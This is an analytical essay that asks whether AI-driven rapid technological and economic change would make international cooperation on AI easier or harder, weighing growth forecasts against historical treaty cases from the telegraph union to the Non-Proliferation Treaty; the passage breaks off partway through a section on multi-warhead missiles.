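# Would rapid technological and economic change make international cooperation on AI easier or harder than history suggests?

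## What would a century of change in ten years mean for cooperation between states?

International cooperation on AI is joint action by governments to shape how the technology develops and who may use it, from regular talks between officials to binding treaties. States have usually taken years to make such arrangements for earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons and civil aviation.

Some researchers expect AI to leave states much less time to reach agreements. They think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could compress roughly a century of technological change into about ten years. The world would probably also become much richer in this "compressed century". Would this make it easier or harder for states to govern AI together than past successes and failures at making treaties suggest?

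A century of change in ten years could make cooperation between states harder or easier. Negotiators would have less time, and a state that fell behind could lose power quickly. But there would also be more wealth to share, governments that do not yet know who will lead might accept fairer rules, and AI could help draft agreements and check compliance.

### The argument for a compressed century

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case for such rapid change on growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster because the hardware available for running AI models expands about 2.5-fold a year, while a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. Together, these trends let the world run roughly 25 times as many equally capable models each year as the year before.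 This growth adds little to total research effort while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. Once AI effort matches human effort, however, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe that rate as 600 times faster than the human one, which compares growth of 2,400% a year with growth of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller but still very large ratio of around 80 to one. Effort that grows 25-fold a year doubles about every eleven weeks, while effort that grows 4% a year doubles about every eighteen years.

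More effort does not bring equally more progress. Researchers make the easy discoveries first ("fishing out"), and people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes"). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the standard relation like this:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the level of technology, I is investment in research, and the left side is the growth rate of technology. The larger φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. A λ below one means that doubling research investment less than doubles the growth rate.

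Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. A rough reconstruction gives a similar number. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times the effort at every point, so the total increase is about 500-fold, and duplicated work raises it further.

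Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this threshold. In it, training runs stop growing, and the growth of hardware and efficiency slows by about 30%. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. That is enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace. Their aggressive scenario adds an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research and so improves much faster than before. They give roughly even odds that such a feedback loop in software would keep accelerating.

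One objection is that research takes more than thinking, since drug trials take time and particle physicists need accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average pace across all fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags. They add that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. As a precaution, they raise the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

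This is a decent reply about the average, but it implies that progress would be uneven, which matters to governments. A century of progress concentrated in software and simulation would differ from the century people remember, which brought vaccines, jet aircraft and power stations. States might face new cyberweapons long before they see new medicines.

The argument also depends heavily on AI matching people at almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, and perhaps within one. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, their speed will limit progress, however many models are running.

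### Why uneven acceleration matters more than speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. States found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

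In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If a century of events were compressed into ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

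Acceleration would do harm only if it were uneven, with technology speeding up more than human thought, elections, negotiation and ratification. If everything sped up together, including thought, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would notice. The 31-hour crisis is frightening because the reader pictures a president who still thinks, sleeps and argues with his advisers at the ordinary rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse isolate this unevenness in a second thought experiment, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its actual dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

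Fixed schedules can slow institutions down, as can slow members. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. Yet the vaccine was authorised less than a year after the virus's genome was published, when the process normally takes many years. Governments can hurry when they are frightened enough, but the steps they cannot skip then take up a larger share of the time.

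Regulators already face a mild version of this in the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The important quantity for diplomacy is therefore how much the technology changes in the time states need to agree on a rule. Faster negotiation would reduce that amount, just as slower technological change would.

### Fast technology without fast growth, and the reverse

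MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish a technology explosion, in which discoveries come much faster, from an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots and output doubles every few years or even every few months. They expect the first to lead to the second, but either could happen without the other.

New hacking methods or weapon designs could transform relations between states while national income barely changes. The reverse happens in a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, where the economy grows explosively without any technological progress because it can keep building AI systems that replace workers. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs little enough relative to the share of income that society saves. They estimate the cost at about $15,000 per worker, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At that price, a savings rate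 of about 20% is enough, which is in line with historical rates in Western countries.

Rapid technological change and rapid economic growth affect cooperation differently. New technology makes rules obsolete and creates new dangers, while growth changes how much states have to share and, if some grow faster than others, which of them are strong enough to break an agreement.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and they give it about even odds of happening by the end of this century. Their main doubts concern regulation, the supply of land, energy and capital, and how quickly firms could automate. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues had earlier pointed to another limit. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, they hold back the whole economy, however productive the rest becomes.

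Sytsma (2025) gets much smaller numbers in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He simulated the years 2025 to 2045 in a world where AI can fully replace human workers and researchers. Growth averaged only 4–6% a year, about 3.8 percentage points more than in a world where AI remains a tool. But where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the gap reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Growth may therefore look ordinary even in a world where AI does most of the work, and the disagreement is largely about whether automation becomes nearly complete.

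Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally take lasting global coordination, because any country that didn't take part would have a strong incentive to go ahead. If they are right, cooperation between states helps determine how fast the change comes, as well as being affected by it.

### The position in late 2026

The growth in AI's abilities fits the compressed century better than the economic figures do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a measure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In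 January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,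 finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark projections at the same success rate give task lengths more than thirty times longer. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project finishes faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. But that seems unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference, which suggests that adoption will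 trail test results.

There is also direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The developer Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. A doubling in one field at one company is well short of a tenfold speed-up across all technology, though it is the kind of early step to expect if the argument is right.

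Economic growth has not kept pace with the technology. US output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) and the fastest pace in three years (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*). An economy growing at 4.3% a year doubles in about sixteen years, compared with under three years at 30%. Some of the US growth also came from companies spending money to build AI, which is different from AI producing the growth. For now, states are dealing with rapid technological change without explosive economic growth.

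### What states would have to agree on, and how

Cooperation can mean very different commitments. The weakest form is dialogue, in which governments exchange information and warnings but promise little else. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link for this purpose in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. States can also agree on shared standards, adopting common tests, reporting rules or technical requirements and applying them at home, as they do for civil aviation.

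Binding limits demand more, because each state gives up something it might want to do, such as training a model above a certain size. They usually depend on verification, which means methods for checking that the other parties comply. The strongest form of cooperation is a joint project, in which states build the technology together and share control of it, much as European countries pool their particle physics research at CERN. Rapid change may not affect all these forms of cooperation in the same way. An alarming accident could start a dialogue within days, even if a binding limit were still years away.

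States usually put binding limits into a treaty. Delegates negotiate a text, and governments then sign it, which signals that they intend to join but normally does not bind them to its terms. Each state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty typically enters into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified it, and sometimes particular countries must be among them.

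The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force twenty months later, in March 1970. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five or six times in that period. If AI could handle a 27-hour task when a treaty that took as long opened for signature, it could handle more than half a year of full-time work by the time the treaty entered into force.

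Whether cooperation gets easier or harder therefore depends on how likely states are to reach an agreement before the capability it is meant to control exists or has spread too widely, and how likely they are to keep complying as the technology and the balance of power change. The comparison is with the same states negotiating over a technology that develops at the usual historical pace.

The overall chance of success is the product of these three chances, so a rise in one can be outweighed by falls in the others. In an invented example, states at the ordinary pace have a 40% chance of reaching an agreement, an 80% chance that it comes in time if they do, and a 75% chance that it then holds, which gives a 24% chance of success overall. Suppose that rapid change frightens governments into talking, and the first figure rises to 60%, while the second falls to 50% and the third to 60%. States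 would then sign one and a half times as many agreements, but the overall chance of success would fall to 18%.

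## When have states cooperated on powerful technologies in the past?

In 1865, twenty European states agreed on common rules for the telegraph, and the organisation they founded still exists. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. They did agree in 1968 on a treaty to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly broke the ban. The outcomes depended mostly on who gained from complying, how easily a state could cheat, and whether any state had to give up a lead or a chance to catch up.

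### The International Telegraph Union

European countries built their first telegraph networks separately, with different equipment and rules. *Paris, 1865* (2015), a history published by the International Telecommunication Union, describes how a telegram crossed from France into the German state of Baden in 1850. At a shared office in Strasbourg, a French operator wrote the message out and gave it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it across the Rhine to Kehl. From there it went out over Baden's lines.

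Governments could remove these delays only by agreeing with their neighbours. Prussia's territory was scattered across Germany, so in 1848 it needed 15 conventions with other German states to connect Berlin to Prussia's borders. The following year Prussia and Austria signed the first treaty to link two states' telegraph lines. A line could not yet carry messages in both directions at once, so telegrams from Austria had priority on even days and those from Prussia on odd days.

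Two regional unions followed, one around Austria and Prussia in 1850 and one around France in 1855. Their rules still differed, so France invited other European states to Paris to replace both sets with a single convention. The conference opened in March 1865 and worked from a complete French draft. Each delegation had one vote, and a simple majority decided. All twenty states signed in May, and the convention took effect the following January. That was quick, but only 11 of the 63 articles were new. The delegates were mostly extending rules their telegraph administrations had been trying out for fifteen years.

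Every member gained, because a telegraph network is worth more when it reaches more places. States had little to gain from cheating, because if one overcharged for foreign telegrams or delayed them, its neighbours would soon notice and could do the same in return. Several great powers took part, and none had to limit its army or its industry. Britain, the most industrialised country, was absent because private companies still ran its telegraphs and the French had not invited it. The members were also careful about giving up authority. They rejected a French proposal for a permanent commission with a delegate from each country, and set up a permanent office only in 1868.

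The union survived wars between its members. Prussia and Denmark had fought each other the year before the conference, and Prussia went on to fight Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The union is now called the International Telecommunication Union, has 193 member states, and works on radio frequencies and technical standards.

The AI equivalent would be an agreement on, for example, shared test methods or a common format for reporting accidents. The history of the telegraph suggests that even rivals can agree on such standards once incompatible systems cost them money. That history is a much weaker guide to agreements that require a state to restrain itself.

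### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a group led by US officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal worked out how the world might do without them. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant, the group instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs.

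President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch kept most of it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the authority would control nuclear energy from the mine onwards, and inspectors would investigate violations. His main change was to add penalties. Acheson and Lilienthal had left them out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office. Baruch insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no state could veto. He wanted a simple majority to decide, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In a speech on 14 June 1946, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead.

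The Soviet Union replied with its own proposal within a week. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones first, then settle the details of control. This would have left the United States exposed, because it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs of its own. The American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, which would have exposed the Soviet Union to foreign officials surveying its mines and factories while the United States was still nuclear-armed.

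Gromyko also objected to losing the veto. The Soviet Union could block any decision in the Security Council, but the United States had far more allies in the wider UN. He complains in a press report from the time, carried in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, that the plan places control within the framework of the United Nations instead of the Security Council.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

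In principle, both countries would have gained by avoiding an arms race. But the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to build one. Each side could also have cheated, the United States by finding reasons to delay giving up its weapons, and the Soviet Union by hiding mines and factories in a vast, closed country.

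A softer plan probably wouldn't have worked either. Dropping Baruch's clause would have removed one Soviet objection and lost little real protection, because punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules were. But Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945 and had little reason to stop halfway while his main rival was ahead.

The negotiators also had ideas and warning. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946. The earliest came from the physicist Niels Bohr, a year before the first nuclear test. This preparation did not change the basic difficulty that one state was ahead and the other expected to catch up.

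### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two superpowers found it easier to agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, which would have been dangerous for both superpowers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, could keep their weapons. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members promised to do without nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear facilities. In return, they could expect help with nuclear power.

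This suited the superpowers very well, since they kept their arsenals and faced fewer potential nuclear enemies. The other members mainly gained reassurance, because a country feels safer going without the bomb if its neighbours do too. Many also had a superpower's protection.

Any country with a sizeable nuclear industry could cheat, because the same plants can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. But power was very unevenly distributed among states, and the two strongest both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to stop working towards nuclear weapons. The IAEA had milder leverage. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from members it finds trying to build weapons.

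The treaty has mostly held. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq cheated while it was a member. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), it came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and hid the extent of its programme from the United States. The nuclear powers have not disarmed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson puts the world's stock at about 12,300 warheads and rising.

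It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Some countries would never have wanted the bomb, and others relied on an ally's. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high, in which case comparing it with today's nine nuclear-armed states makes the treaty look more effective than it was.

In a similar bargain for AI, the United States and China would keep the most capable systems and jointly deny them to others. Ferguson recommends something close to this. But most countries lost little economically by giving up the bomb, and even the civilian nuclear technology they received in return turned out to have modest value. Nuclear power supplied under 4% of the world's primary energy in 2024, by Ferguson's figures. A country that gave up the best AI systems might lose a large part of its future income, so it would presumably want much more in exchange.

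### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Three years later, states signed a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any action.

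Countries with nuclear weapons seemed to lose little by joining the ban on biological weapons, which are slow and hard to control in battle. The ban might also keep poorer countries from using biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. Other members gained some protection from a horrible weapon. However, cheating was easy because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

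The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it cheated on a large scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Yeltsin finally admitted that the programme had existed. Soviet scientists who defected said that many of their colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections, an honest American government had no good way to convince them otherwise.

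Iraq also built biological weapons after signing the convention in 1972. It concealed most of that programme for years after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors learned about it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family quarrel.

The convention had some value. Most members seem to have had no such programme, and governments that do want biological weapons now have to hide them. But it failed to restrain one of the two states whose compliance mattered most. States met two of the three conditions for success by reaching an agreement and doing so in reasonable time, but the agreement did not hold.

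In these four cases, no leading state gave up an advantage it still valued. The telegraph convention did not require it, the nuclear powers kept their bombs in 1968, and the United States had abandoned biological weapons before it signed the ban. The Baruch Plan, which would have ended the American nuclear monopoly, failed. Leading states have given up valued advantages in other cases, such as when the great powers scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Still, a treaty that required the leader in AI to slow down would be unusual.

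### How often rivals limit their weapons

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often states cooperate, but some systematic data exist for arms control. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly one every seventeen months worldwide. Such agreements are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

Even this low figure overstates voluntary cooperation between equals, because the count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles's limits on Germany's forces after the First World War. It also covers everything from demilitarised zones to global bans, so most of the 225 did not restrain a major new technology.

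The figure is also not a success rate, which would require knowing how many times states tried and failed to reach an agreement, or could have benefited from one but never tried. Nobody has a natural way to count the missed opportunities. Coe and Vaynman instead look at how much states spend on weapons without any agreed limit. Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016. The three settings they study (Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. States agreed to few limits in these settings, and even the superpowers signed relatively few agreements. Coe and Vaynman think the main reason is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets.

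Agreements also cluster in time. According to *Arms Control* (Edelman 2021), many specialists regard 1988 to 1998 as a golden era, with agreements on long-range nuclear missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. The Cold War was ending and governments' aims had changed, though the weapons were no easier to count. The long-run average rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to any particular decade.

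Vaynman explains some of this timing by arguing that rivals are more likely to reach agreements when domestic upheaval makes each less sure of what the other wants. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, it won't bother to negotiate, but if a new leader or a political crisis lowers that to 50%, a deal with strict inspections may be worth the risk. Uncertainty can also push friendlier states towards formal agreements. A government that was confident of its neighbour's restraint may have relied on an informal understanding, but it will want a written agreement once it has doubts.

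An invented example shows why a suspicious government needs both the doubt and the inspections. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30, or only 5 if inspections catch the cheating early. Inspections reduce the state's payoff by 1.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
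|---|---|---|
| 90% | −26 | −4.5 |
| 50% | −10 | +1.5 |

The state signs only in the bottom right-hand case.

Vaynman opens with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's defeat in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

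If she is right, rapid change could create openings for agreement as well as dangers, since economic upheaval often brings new leaders to power. But her argument concerns doubt about a rival's intentions, and doubt about what a technology will be able to do next year might make a government more reluctant to commit itself. The 1987 treaty also drew on years of earlier talks, including a round that failed between 1980 and 1983, so an opening may be of little use to negotiators who have nothing prepared.

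In quantitative research summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse finds that rivalry between two major powers makes little overall difference to their support for arms control, because it raises both the drawbacks and the benefits of a deal. Among smaller states, he finds that rivalry with a major power reduces support, because major powers can shape the terms in their own favour. Competition between the United States and China therefore doesn't by itself rule out an agreement, though smaller countries may distrust whatever the two of them design.

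### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

Ferguson looks mainly at arms races. Writing in June 2026, he sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. He says that Cold War arms control agreements did not come until the 1970s, because the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, and that even then they were fragile. The date is right for limits on the superpowers' own arsenals, which began with the SALT talks, but both countries had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

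Yet Ferguson argues for an agreement. He compares the American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He thinks China has good reason to fear an American cyberattack and might respond by seizing control of Taiwan's chip exports before it is too late. He concludes that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind, and that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race, partly because it already spends more on interest than on defence.

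Ferguson's own analogy is awkward for his recommendation, because the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946, yet it refused a deal and built a bomb. A state that is behind has a reason to negotiate if it expects to fall further behind, but a reason to wait if it expects to catch up. His recommendation therefore depends on China being more pessimistic about its prospects than Stalin was, which he doesn't establish.

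In *International Organization and Industrial Change* (1994), the political scientist Craig Murphy gives a more hopeful account, arguing that international organisations and industry grew up together from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. New industries needed markets larger than one country, and international bodies helped create these by connecting networks and setting common standards. The telegraph union was an early example, and the organisations founded around the United Nations after 1945 did similar work for later industries. People noticed the pattern at the time. According to the ITU, the head of Norway's telegraphs told a conference in 1885 that other, equally important unions had emerged from the telegraph union.

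On this view, an AI boom should increase demand for international organisations, because companies will want to sell abroad without meeting different rules in each country. That seems plausible for standards, but Europe's technical unions were flourishing in 1914 and did not stop their members from going to war. It is also discouraging that some of the biggest steps in building international institutions came after the two world wars.

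Assadi looks much further back, to the thousands of years over which bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to small farming societies, then to large agricultural civilisations, and finally to a connected world economy with one or a few superpowers. If that trend continued to its end, it would produce a world government. But Assadi also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that groups have competed throughout history, so he treats the question of whether a world government will emerge as open.

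The growth of political units is poor evidence of an ability to cooperate, because many of them grew by conquest. Assadi's better evidence comes from cases where no higher authority governed the states involved. For example, states cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and very different countries have ended up with similar rules on human cloning.

Ferguson and Murphy disagree less than they appear to, because they examine different kinds of cooperation. States have agreed fairly easily on standards that help everyone trade, and powerful states have sometimes worked together to keep weapons from others. States have rarely agreed to limit a capability that the leading states are still competing over. Based on precedent alone, we would expect AI standards to be the easiest to agree on, joint efforts to keep dangerous AI from others to be harder, and limits on the AI capabilities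 that leading states are competing over to be the hardest.

### Why the record is weak evidence

If the telegraph union and the Non-Proliferation Treaty count as successes, and the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention as failures, the success rate is 50%. But if these four cases were independent random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%, which rules out almost nothing. Reasonable people could also score the cases differently, since the Biological Weapons Convention restrained some countries and the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to restrain others.

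The historical cases are also not a random sample. People remember the Baruch Plan because nuclear weapons turned out to matter so much, and the telegraph union because it lasted. Scholars looking for models tend to make similar choices. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compare possible AI bodies with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the IAEA and CERN, all of which exist and work. They also mention the Atomic Development Authority, which was never created, but no such comparison can include organisations that no one proposed.

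A list of treaties and attempted treaties also leaves out technologies that nobody tried to govern. Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, and people might well have rejected farming if they could have chosen together. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew and displaced the others. Negotiation was impossible, so there was no attempted treaty to list.

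The record of compliance with past agreements is also biased, because states prefer to sign agreements they expect to be able to keep, and some treaties mostly commit them to do what they would have done anyway. Good compliance with easy agreements does not show that states would comply with harder ones.

The four cases are also connected, so they provide less information than four independent ones would. Three involve the same two superpowers within 26 years, and officials drew on earlier attempts when they designed later ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections, which Acheson and Lilienthal had thought inadequate, but uses them for a much less ambitious goal.

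Finally, none of these technologies both arrived quickly and made the world much richer. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938 and the United States had a bomb by 1945, but nuclear energy never made the world much richer. The telegraph was part of an industrial revolution that did, but 28 years passed between England's first electric line and the Paris convention. At ten times the speed, those 28 years would shrink to less than three, and the 15 years of smaller agreements that made the Paris conference so easy would shrink to 18 months.

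## Can agreements be made and revised fast enough?

Governments already struggle to keep up with technology at its ordinary rate of change, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes technology writer Larry Downes's 2009 law that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". This is partly because legislators write rules for the technology that exists at the time. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The institutions that could update a rule are also slow. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's business practices in 2001, it complained that the conduct was six years old.

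Treaties are slower still, because a state can usually refuse to join and ratification comes after the bargaining. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) argues that nobody can fully specify the rules for AI at any one time, so the rules have to keep changing as AI does.

Acting early has its own difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments could control it fairly easily but don't know what to control. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control. States have faced this dilemma with weapons at least twice, and both times they lost control of the technology.

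### The ban on bombing from balloons

In July 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1)*). According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), the American delegate William Crozier argued that balloons drifted too unpredictably to be of military use and might kill people uninvolved in the fighting. He proposed the five-year limit because he expected balloons to improve.

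Aircraft improved before the ban took effect in September 1900. Count Zeppelin flew his first airship that July, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. President Theodore Roosevelt called for a second conference in 1904, but the Russo-Japanese War delayed it until 1907, and the ban expired in September 1905.

By 1907 the great powers had changed their minds about the 1899 ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan as parties to the original *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, but not Britain. None of those five joined the renewed version, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. As the Lieber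 Institute explains, France led the world in military aviation, Germany had a large fleet of airships and Russia was building one, while Britain and the United States had almost nothing in the air. The new declaration applied only if every state in a war had joined it, so it did not bind any state in the First World War.

The speed of technological change was partly to blame for the ban's failure. States gave up nothing by accepting the ban in 1899, because the weapon didn't work, but by 1907 it would have meant the air powers giving up something they valued. If progress had been slower, states could have renewed the ban while the weapon was still useless, and perhaps got used to having the ban. But a permanent ban in 1899 might not have done any better, because governments that expected aircraft to improve could have refused to sign.

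The 1907 conference did produce one rule that new inventions could not make obsolete. The laws of war already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" at France's proposal. That wording covers missiles and drones, which nobody at the conference had in mind. But the rule is also much weaker, because it left armies free to bomb any defended town.

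### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s the United States developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

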